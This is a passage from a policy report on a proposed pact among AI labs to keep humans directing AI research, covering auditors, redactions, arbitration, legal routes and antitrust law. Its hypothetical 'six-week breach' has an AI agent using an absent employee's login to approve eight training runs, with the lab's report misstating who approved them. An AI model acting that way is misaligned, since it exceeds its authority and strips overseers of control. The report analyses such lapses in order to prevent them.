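Whistleblower protection currently has gaps. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and a general state law protects others who report a breach of the law to the government. Breaking a private contract with Google isn't a breach of the law, so an OpenAI engineer who reported it might not be protected by either law. The pact should bar labs from punishing anyone who talks to the assessor, and give every employee a direct way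 to reach the assessor.

### What redactions and agreed scopes could hide

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it, though it removed nothing. Under the new terms, Anthropic can redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

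But Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment of AI research that METR published three weeks after the new terms. METR had begun the assessment in August. It also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica points out. A pact would have to require that the terms be written into the contract, since a lab can change terms it has only announced.

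In November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report, including the redacted evidence. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, repeating the company's commercial reasons for the redactions, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). If Anthropic won't show the evidence to Parliament, it is unlikely to show it to OpenAI. Both companies might accept an arbitrator bound to secrecy.

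Even if labs may withhold only narrow categories of information, they could still hide a breach. An approval record for a training run will usually describe the model's design, so a lab could black out most of it. Legal privilege is a bigger problem, because a lab that suspected a breach would probably ask its lawyers to investigate and might then be able to withhold their report. The contract should list facts that no lab may withhold from the assessor or the arbitrator, including when each run started, who approved it, how long they had the proposal open, and roughly how much computing it used. A lab could keep its lawyers' advice private but would still have to disclose the underlying logs.

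OpenAI's restrictions could hide more, because Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo, "I approve whatever the agent suggests," but the records contain only prompt, polite approvals. If OpenAI declined to confirm the remark, Apollo could say so and explain that this limited its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the researcher had said.

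Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those might well be the models directing research. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee would learn of a problem before any rival, and might be the only body outside OpenAI's management ever to learn of it.

### Who decides that a lab has broken the rule

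An assessor's disagreement with a lab doesn't necessarily have any consequences. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Publishing these views puts pressure on Anthropic to improve its reports, but doesn't give METR the power to decide that the models have crossed the threshold.

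Under a pact, the assessor should establish the facts and somebody else should rule on them. If an assessor such as METR did both, it would be judging the quality of its own investigation, and a lab could reasonably object. A panel of three arbitrators, none holding shares in a signatory, could rule on the narrow question of whether a named person with the authority to refuse approved the run before it began and can explain why. If the lab had lost the relevant records, the panel should presume they would have counted against the lab.

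Disputes about access should also go to an outside panel, because a lab accused of a breach shouldn't decide whether the assessor may see the logs that would prove it. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a complaint to its point of contact, then to executives, and then to the board committee, but all of them belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation. The panel should have deadlines, perhaps two weeks for an interim order and two months for a final one, because a slow response can make cheating profitable.

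### Legal routes

Five kinds of law could turn a finding into a sanction. The details below are as they stood in early December 2026.

| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | What the lab could face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract between labs | Another signatory, or a third party named in the contract | A valid contract, a breach and, for damages, a loss or an agreed sum | Damages, or an order to stop using a model |
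| Deception, under the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | An order; more than $50,000 per violation if the lab breaks it |
| Securities fraud, under Rule 10b-5 | Investors, or the Securities and Exchange Commission | A materially false statement made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also prove reliance and a resulting loss | Investors' losses, or fines |
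| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | That a large developer broke its own published framework, or made a materially false statement about following it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The state attorney general | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | That the provider of a powerful general-purpose model broke its duties, intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

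Only the contract could create a duty of human direction where none existed before, but the damages for breaching it would be hard to measure. If OpenAI's agents approved their own training runs for a month, nobody could say exactly how much Google had lost. The labs could agree on a sum in advance, but American courts enforce such a clause only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm, and may strike it out if it looks like a punishment. If a lab expected to gain $300 million by cheating and had a 50% chance of getting caught, the damages would have to exceed $600 million to deter it. A court might refuse to enforce a clause that large if the lab's rivals would probably lose only $200 million.

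An order would therefore work better than damages. The contract could let an arbitrator stop a lab from using or releasing any model from an unapproved run until people had reviewed the run, which would take away some of the lead as well as the profit. Such an order could come quickly, because the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce normally require an emergency arbitrator to decide within 15 days of receiving the file. US courts can overturn a final award only on narrow grounds such as corruption. Penalties that rivals imposed on one another directly would carry more antitrust risk.

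Enforcing a contract also requires somebody willing to complain. If all the signatories were letting their agents approve training runs, none would want an investigation. The contract could therefore name an independent nonprofit as a beneficiary with its own right to bring a case.

Deception claims depend on what the lab has told the public. A specific factual statement, such as "A person approves every large training run", can support a claim if it is false, but "we are committed to human oversight" is probably too vague. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because breaking it later doesn't prove that the company was lying when it made it. The Federal Trade Commission also can't usually fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so its main tool is an order that exposes the company to large fines if it does it again.

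Consumer law can apply to claims about how a company makes its product. In 2002 California's highest court allowed a lawsuit over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million. A rival lab could also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, if the false claim appeared in marketing and the rival lost business because of it. The rival would have to show that customers cared who had approved a training run, and many may only care whether the model works.

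Securities law matters more now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, as those of Meta and Google's parent Alphabet have for years, and the sums can be much larger. Suppose a listed lab is worth $1 trillion and its share price falls by 3% when investors learn that a statement about human approval was false. Investors who bought 1% of the shares after the statement and still hold them would lose about $300 million. But the price might not fall, because some investors might be pleased that the lab had automated more than its rivals. The lab could also shield many forecasts from liability by including suitable warnings. And the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence violates the part of Rule 10b-5 that investors usually rely on only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

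### Putting the same duty in every safety framework

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. This is the closest California comes to regulating automated AI research, but each company decides how to manage these risks. A lab could comply by writing that an AI reviewer approves its training runs under automated monitoring, and then following that procedure.

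The EU has a similar gap. Developers can follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to assess the risk of loss of control, and to consider a model's ability to automate AI research when they do, but it doesn't reserve any research decision for a person. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, so a lab might argue that a model it used only internally was exempt.

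None of these public-law routes creates a duty to keep humans directing AI research. Most of them enforce what a company has already said, which gives companies an incentive to say little.

A pact could use these laws by requiring each lab to put the same sentence in its framework, such as "No large training run begins until a named employee with authority to refuse it has approved it in writing." A lab that broke this rule would also break its framework, so California's attorney general could act even if the other labs preferred not to. An employee who reported the breach to the state would also have better legal protection. The framework should explain that the rule is meant to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, or the lab might argue that the rule was an optional addition that the law doesn't cover.

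SB 53 wouldn't stop a lab from deleting the rule from its framework, because a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The contract should therefore require the other signatories' consent to any change that weakens the rule, or at least several months' notice.

Five sponsors of state AI laws, from New York, Illinois and California, have asked for something similar. On September 3, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on all frontier labs to jointly negotiate and set up a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They didn't regard it as a substitute for government action, but wanted the labs to start because AI might advance faster than governments could respond.

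State AI laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court could strike one down and Congress could replace them all. General contract law would probably survive, since it isn't specific to AI. Labs that want the duty to last should therefore put it in the contract as well as in their frameworks, so that they don't have to rely on California to enforce it.

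### What the nuclear industry had

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the counterexample to Responsible Care, in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against all of them.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The inspectors watch people at work, interview them and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but presents them at meetings of the utilities' chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant did badly has to face the others.

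Financial and legal penalties reinforce the embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and can close them. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been warning the plant's owner for years. After the shutdown, INPO wrote to the owner's board that the company's management was still failing, and the president and chief executive soon left.

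AI labs have the beginnings of inspection, and METR's right to publish is better for the public than INPO's secrecy. They lack almost everything else:

- a common standard for human approval, and ratings that would let one lab's board compare it with another's
- an insurer that charges a badly run lab more
- a US regulator that licenses training and can halt it

AI companies have less reason than utilities to help one another. A utility in Georgia doesn't lose customers when a plant in Pennsylvania improves, so it can lend an experienced engineer for an inspection. Anthropic is very unlikely to let a senior Google researcher spend two weeks watching its training runs. Independent assessors could replace the visiting engineers, but they won't always know as much about running a frontier lab as the people who do it.

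The labs could copy part of the system without a new law. The assessor could score each lab's approval process and present all the scores to the signatories' boards together. Cloud companies or lenders could write the score into their contracts and give worse terms to labs that scored badly. Those terms would matter to labs that need hundreds of billions of dollars of computing. But lenders want to be repaid, so they might prefer a fast lab to a careful one.

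### A six-week breach

Suppose three labs have signed a pact by early 2027, and each has put the approval rule in its framework. One of them, Lab A, sells its models worldwide and has annual revenue of $50 billion. On March 1 the employee who approves large training runs goes on leave, and a manager under pressure to finish a model gives the employee's login to an AI agent. Over the next six weeks the agent approves eight large runs. The lab's report on April 1 lists the first five as approved by a person.

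An auditor who checked only that every run had a valid login would pass the lab, and an assessor whose agreed scope covered some other run might too. In this case, a colleague notices that the absent employee is still approving proposals and tells the pact's assessor, who compares the approvals with the staff calendar. On April 12 the assessor confronts Lab A, and the lab takes the login back.

The other two labs go to arbitration. By early May an emergency arbitrator has ordered Lab A to stop using the models from the eight runs in its research. The full panel confirms the breach in June, orders people to review each run, and awards the agreed damages. It must also decide how long the models stay out of use. A six-week ban would match the length of the breach, but a lab that expected to get caught only half the time would still gain on average. A twelve-week ban would remove that gain, but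 the panel could impose it only if the contract allowed it and the panel didn't consider it a punishment.

California could seek up to $8 million if each run counted as a separate violation, and New York up to $22 million if it treated the last seven runs as repeat offences. The false April report might add a little more. The combined maximum for the runs is $30 million, about five hours of Lab A's revenue. The cases would still be worth bringing for the public finding, which customers and investors could use. If the labs had left the rule out of their frameworks, the states would probably have no case.

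The Federal Trade Commission could act if Lab A's website had said that a person approved every large run. Investors could sue if the lab had repeated the claim to them during those six weeks and the share price fell when the truth came out. The European Commission could in theory fine Lab A $1.5 billion, but it would have to prove that the lapse broke the lab's duties on systemic risk. A contested case could take years, and by then the models from the eight runs could have helped to train several generations of successors. Of these bodies, only the emergency arbitrator could act within weeks.

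## Antitrust limits on agreements between labs

The contract that the three labs signed in that example might be illegal. Agreements between competitors to limit how they compete are suspect under American antitrust law, and frontier labs compete on research as well as on price. Subscribers have already sued over something much vaguer than a contract. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The four subscribers want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

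### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

An agreement doesn't have to be written or enforceable to count under antitrust law, and calling it "voluntary" makes no difference. The Seoul commitments might count even though no signatory can enforce them, but they would be fairly safe from a legal challenge because a promise to publish a safety framework hardly restrains trade. Courts can also infer a secret agreement from what companies do, but similar behaviour alone isn't enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company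 could have had its own reasons for not expanding.

Once there is an agreement, a court usually applies one of two tests. Under the per se rule, it finds some agreements between competitors illegal without considering their justification. The rule covers price fixing, dividing up markets and plain limits on output, and the Justice Department can criminally prosecute people for such agreements.

Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. The plaintiff has to show a substantial harm, such as higher prices or worse products. If it does, the defendants have to show a benefit to competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved that benefit in a less restrictive way. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the court's choice of test matters a great deal.

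### Whether a human-direction rule restricts output

A coordinated pause looks very much like a limit on output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, describes it as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He thinks a court that saw it that way would condemn it per se. The same goes for several pacing rules that a pact might borrow. If rivals agreed to use at most 5% of their computing to make models more capable, they would limit the development of their products by formula.

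A rule that people must approve research decisions is easier to defend, because it doesn't cap anything. Suppose a lab starts six large training runs a week, and each must first wait two days for approval. The lab can still start six a week, but each model arrives two days later. It can hire more approvers to shorten the delay, and they can approve as many runs as they like. The lab also sets its own prices and release dates. The rule would then resemble a safety standard, such as a requirement that a qualified engineer sign the plans for a bridge.

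A plaintiff would reply that companies compete on how they work as well as on how much they sell. The reason for a pact is that a lab that keeps people in charge might lose ground to rivals that don't. In antitrust terms, the labs would be agreeing not to compete on one way of doing research faster. If AI-directed research became twice as productive, the rule might hold back every signatory's models, and customers would have no better alternative. If an executive wrote in an email that the pact "stops Google getting ahead", that would greatly help the plaintiff's case.

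The approval rule probably falls under the rule of reason, because courts reserve the per se rule for arrangements they know well and this one is new. But some of the terms needed to make it effective carry more legal risk. To close the contractor loophole, a pact would have to bar signatories from releasing a model whose developer had not kept approval records. Courts call an agreement among competitors not to deal with certain suppliers a group boycott, and they sometimes condemn it per se. A penalty that barred a lab from using a model would also take that model off the market. The labs would have to show that they needed each of these terms, as well as the rule itself.

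### Safety as a defence

The Supreme Court explained its hostility to limits on output in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television and how often each team could appear. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued. The Court said it would ordinarily condemn such a limit per se, but that a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some rules. It therefore applied the rule of reason, but the association still lost because its plan raised prices and reduced the number of games on television.

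Labs would have trouble using the antitrust exception for sports leagues. Football needs common rules, whereas labs have sold models for years without a pact. Labs could argue that customers can't get trustworthy AI unless labs cooperate, but they would then have to admit that their current models aren't trustworthy.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger obstacle to such agreements. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to bid too low and do shoddy work, endangering the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good, and that judges couldn't make an exception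 for dangerous products.

This causes trouble for a pact even under the rule of reason. Suppose subscribers show that the pact delayed better models, and the labs answer that human approval makes models more reliable. The subscribers could then say that each lab was free to promise human approval on its own and let customers choose. The labs' truthful answer is that any lab keeping that promise alone would have fallen behind rivals that automated. That amounts to saying that competition produces too little safety, which is close to what the engineers argued.

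In a third case, the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association in January 1969, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete on pollution controls. According to the complaint, they shared patents and agreed to fit new devices only on dates that suited them all. They planned to hold back exhaust controls in California until the 1967 model year, and fitted them a year earlier only after the state approved devices made by other firms. In October 1969 the companies accepted a consent decree, a court order that settles a case without deciding who was right. They admitted nothing, but the order barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls or swapping confidential research on the subject.

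The decree has no force as precedent, but it shows that the government may see an agreement to slow research as an antitrust offence even if nobody fixes a price. Labs should be in a better position than the car makers, because they would be holding back capabilities to make them safer, whereas the car makers were holding back a safety technology. That advantage would shrink if the pact also slowed safety research or stopped a lab from being more careful than its rivals. The contract should therefore say that the approval rule is a minimum, and that any lab may do more and advertise that it does.

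### How risky each design is

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four ways to organise a pause. The same comparison can cover human approval, which should be less risky than a pause under each of the designs below.

| Design | Is there an agreement between labs? | Risk for an approval rule | Risk for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab makes its own pledge | No, unless they arranged it privately | Very low | Low |
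| Each publicly promises to act if named rivals do | Possibly, once a rival accepts | Low to moderate | High |
| Labs write a shared standard and each decides whether to follow it | Yes, on the wording | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Possibly, depending on the terms | Moderate | High |
| A formal pact with penalties | Yes | Moderate to high | Very high |

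Separate pledges carry the least antitrust risk because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Google could read about Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research and decide on its own to adopt the same wait. But if Google's executives had first called Anthropic privately to settle on 14 days, the two announcements would be evidence of an agreement.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the subscribers' complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs argue that the coordination took place largely on September 12, when Amodei published his first pacing essay and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably. They also cite the July statement by lab employees. Praising a rival's essay is not the same as promising to do what it says, and *Twombly* requires more than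 that. The July statement is even weaker evidence, since the employees were asking the government to act, and the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. The plaintiffs would have a much better case if the labs' private messages contained a deal.

#### Conditional promises

A public promise to slow down if named rivals do the same is riskier, because it can look like an offer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an "invitation to collude" even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it brought such a case against Valassis, one of two companies that printed nearly all the coupon booklets in American newspapers. On a public call with investors, Valassis's chief executive had said what the company would charge if its rival stopped competing for Valassis's customers, and threatened to resume cutting prices otherwise. Valassis settled and accepted an order not to do it again.

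Anthropic's June offer is some way from an agreement with its rivals. It was about safety, named no rivals, and said only what the company "expects" it would do. It was also addressed to governments and the public, who have good reasons to want to know. The changes that would make the offer more useful to a rival would also increase the antitrust risk. If Anthropic named Google and OpenAI, set a date and dropped the word "expect", those companies could accept simply by doing what it asked, and a court might find an agreement. A lab could reduce this risk by tying its promise to a new law or an independent finding of danger instead of a competitor's reply.

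#### Standards and auditors

Companies often agree on technical standards, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court said that agreeing on a standard means agreeing not to make certain products, but that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgment and nobody with a financial interest can bias the process. The defendant lost the case. It and other makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members to vote down a rival plastic product, which was rejected by 394 votes to 390.

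The Frontier Model Forum could keep the legal risk of publishing a definition of human approval moderate by having outsiders help write it and leaving members free to ignore it. But that freedom means the standard alone wouldn't stop a lab from automating its research.

Antitrust law looks at the substance of an arrangement, so labs could be found to have agreed with one another even if each signed a contract only with a shared auditor. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's decision against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each toy maker dealt only with the retailer, but went along on the condition that the others did too. The court accepted that the toy makers had in effect agreed among themselves.

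The antitrust risk therefore depends largely on whether one lab's duties change with another's results. If METR checks Google's approvals under a contract with Google, and OpenAI's under a contract with OpenAI, the contracts could be almost as safe as separate pledges. But if a failed test at Google requires OpenAI to stop work, Felstead thinks the arrangement may function like a coordinated limit on output. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the labs an arguable case for review under the rule of reason, but wouldn't guarantee it.

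#### The formal pact

Felstead argues that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection would make labs comply with a pause, but would also prove to a court that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were. A pact to keep humans directing AI research, with monthly reports, a joint assessor and an arbitrator, would have all four features.

A written agreement with penalties carries less antitrust risk for an approval rule than for a pause. Such an agreement is illegal only if it restrains trade unreasonably, and plenty of lawful joint ventures have detailed contracts with penalties. A plaintiff challenging a pause might have little left to prove after showing that the agreement existed, but one challenging an approval rule would still have to show that it harmed competition. The labs could reduce their risk by letting an independent panel set the penalties and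 by limiting those penalties to what is needed to undo a breach.

### The case for professional standards

O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, considers whether such a rule would carry less antitrust risk as a professional standard. Lawyers, doctors and engineers are subject to antitrust law, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), when it struck down a minimum fee schedule for lawyers. But in a footnote, the Court said that a profession's public service might sometimes justify different treatment.

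Later cases built on that footnote. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court considered a dentists' code that restricted advertisements for low prices. Patients find it hard to judge dental work, so restrictions on misleading advertisements might help them choose, and the Court required a full analysis before the code could be condemned. O'Keefe concludes that a rule arguably qualifies for the rule of reason if a professional body issues it, it doesn't directly affect prices or output, and it corrects a market failure such as customers knowing less than the professionals. A professional society could therefore forbid AI engineers to build unsafe systems.

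A rule requiring human direction of AI research would fit fairly well in a professional code of ethics. The National Society of Professional Engineers lost an antitrust case over its code in 1978, but O'Keefe knew of no other antitrust case against an engineering code. The society still has a code, which bars members from signing any plan "not prepared under their direction and control". An AI engineers' society could adopt the same rule for training runs. The engineering society's ethics board has also told a computer engineer not to write software that would understate a power plant's pollution.

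O'Keefe claims only that courts might judge the pact under the rule of reason, not that it would survive that test. The benefits would also have to go to customers, so protecting the general public from dangerous AI wouldn't count. That is a serious limit, because people who never bought a model would suffer as much as anyone if labs lost control of AI. The labs would have to stress reliability, which is a real benefit but probably not why they want the pact.

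Two other cases in O'Keefe's paper are less encouraging. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected dentists' defence that their agreement not to send X-rays to insurers protected patients. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), an appeals court applied the rule of reason to an ethical rule that kept doctors from working with chiropractors, because the doctors said they were defending scientific medicine. O'Keefe treats *Wilk* as the best analogy for AI, but the association lost after a second trial, and the appeals court upheld that result in 1990.

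A professional code would also be hard to enforce. AI engineers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence, so one expelled from a professional society could keep working. Many engineers also own shares in their labs, so a court might not see them as disinterested. An approver could still cite the code when a manager wanted a quick signature.

### Watching rivals and responding

Labs could also try to keep humans in charge without an agreement. Competitors are allowed to watch one another and adjust, as petrol stations do when they match the price across the road. Anthropic could announce that people approve all its large training runs and publish monthly figures on those approvals, without telling anyone else what to do. If Google did the same, each could continue as long as the other's figures showed that it was still doing so.

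The threat of retaliation can lead labs to keep humans in charge of AI research without any promise between them, just as it sustains cooperation in other repeated games. Economists call this tacit collusion when it involves prices, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit it.

Amodei wrote that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered in September that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption to start work, and said it would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that frontier companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is surely right for testing models and sharing what goes wrong.

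The argument that labs can act without an agreement is less convincing for a lasting limit on research. Labs that don't talk can't settle what counts as approval, so one may think it is matching a rival that is actually doing something easier. They also can't inspect each other, and a lab that suspects a rival's figures are false can complain only to a regulator. Labs could agree to exchange information, but antitrust law covers that agreement too. Courts judge such exchanges by their effects and are most suspicious when a few large competitors privately share current business details. Publishing the figures would be safer.

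The labs could get some of the benefits of a pact by combining these approaches. An open body could define what counts as human approval. Each lab could then decide independently to follow the definition, hire an assessor and publish the results. No lab would have an obligation to its rivals, so the legal risk would be fairly low, but any lab could stop at any time.

### Ways to get permission

Labs that want a real pact have five main ways to reduce the risk, and none of them covers everything.

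| Route | What the labs would get | What would stay exposed |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and no triple damages | Limits on members' own products and outside research |
| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether it now intends to sue | Suits by states and customers, or a change of mind |
| New federal guidelines | An idea of how the agencies would judge a pact | Courts and other plaintiffs, who can ignore them |
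| Defense Production Act agreement | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims | Anything outside the approved terms, and foreign law |
| A statute requiring human approval | No antitrust problem for what the law requires | Extra terms that the labs add themselves |

#### The research act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act encourages competitors to do research together. If they register a joint venture with the government, courts must apply the rule of reason, and a winning plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. The act would probably cover a project by several labs to develop a test of whether people were really directing research.

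The act probably wouldn't cover a duty to keep humans in charge of AI research. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide products, which is why Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Congress amend it to allow pauses tied to specific dangers. It also excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, except to protect the venture's own secrets. A pact would consist almost entirely of restrictions on that other research, since its purpose is to govern what each lab does internally.

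The act also protects bodies that write standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, but this protection doesn't cover the companies taking part. The Forum might qualify if it opened up its procedures, but the protection wouldn't extend to Google or OpenAI.

#### Letters and guidelines

A business review letter would be quicker. The labs would send the Justice Department a draft of their pact, and the department could answer that it has no present intention to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead thinks labs may not have asked because, if the department declined to say, they would have drawn attention to themselves and learned nothing. Even a favourable letter states only a present intention, but it would make a criminal case very unlikely, and requesting it would force the labs to describe exactly what they wanted to do.

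The government currently has no general guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement on February 23, 2026, but had not yet released a draft, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress on July 1. In November, experts consulted by the Chamber were still asking for guidance on AI safety.

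The 2000 guidelines wouldn't have helped much. They offered a "safety zone" to competitors with a combined market share of up to 20%, and another to joint research if at least three independent efforts could replace it. A pact that included most frontier labs would fail both tests. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants the agencies to bring back the 20% zone and confirm that safety standards would be judged under the rule of reason if they are open and don't discriminate. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) would keep the main themes of the 2000 guidelines and clarify when a restriction counts as part of a legitimate joint project. That clarification would matter more to the labs than a safety zone, because they would be too large to qualify for one.

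#### The Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may be the existing law best suited to agreements between labs. It lets the president, or an official acting for him, invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps the national defence. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims under federal and state law, including claims by private plaintiffs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic.

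The procedure is demanding because the government has to find a threat to national defence, run the meetings and give public notice. The attorney general also has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials might accept that uncontrolled AI research inside a lab is a security problem, but labs could not use the procedure unless officials wanted the pact.

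Informal government encouragement doesn't exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and said that federal officials knew and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they hadn't used the procedure Congress had provided. Trump's signature on the White House Accord would therefore not protect a pact that the companies later added to it. Nor would the state legislators' call in September for labs to negotiate a pacing framework protect the labs if they agreed on one.

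#### A statute

A law requiring human approval would solve most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would also bind labs that never wanted to sign an agreement. But the law would protect only what it required. California's SB 53, for example, doesn't require human approval, so it wouldn't protect an agreement among three labs to put the same approval rule in their safety frameworks and not to weaken it without one another's consent.

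Congress could instead grant an exemption. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier models. Felstead favors the idea. The draft would protect labs that warned one another about an agent that had approved its own training run. But it covers exchanging information and assistance, so it might not protect a promise to keep people in charge.

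Neither law seems likely to pass soon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that "there is no world" in which he would give the most powerful companies in history such an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed one, though many wanted guidance or a review letter. One objected to letting the agencies balance safety against competition at all, because the engineers' case may forbid it and the agencies would soon have to weigh other social goals too.

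### Other plaintiffs and Europe

Even if the Justice Department doesn't object to a pact, others can still sue. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case normally collect three times their losses, plus legal fees. Suppose a pact covers 10 million subscribers, and a court finds that slower progress reduced the value of each subscription by $1 a month. Over a year the subscribers would lose $120 million, and the labs would owe them $360 million, which the plaintiffs could collect entirely from any one lab. If the research act applied, the labs would owe $120 million.

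A pact might survive an antitrust suit by subscribers, because they would have to prove how good the models would have been without it, which is hard to do for models that were never built. But the labs would have to hand over internal documents and might spend years in court, so their lawyers might advise against a pact even if they expected to win.

State attorneys general can sue for their residents under federal law, and most states have antitrust laws of their own, so they don't have to follow the federal government's enforcement decisions. In the third quarter of 2026, the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with a large landlord in its case over RealPage, a company whose software helps set rents. Meanwhile, a court let a bipartisan group of states continue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up*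 (2026).

The European Union applies its own rules to any agreement that affects its market, wherever the companies are based. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions those that limit or control "technical development". Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

The European Commission has used that wording against car makers too. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over meetings about diesel engines between 2009 and 2014. They and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the tank. Like the 1969 decree, the case suggests that labs would be much safer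 agreeing on a minimum standard than agreeing not to exceed one.

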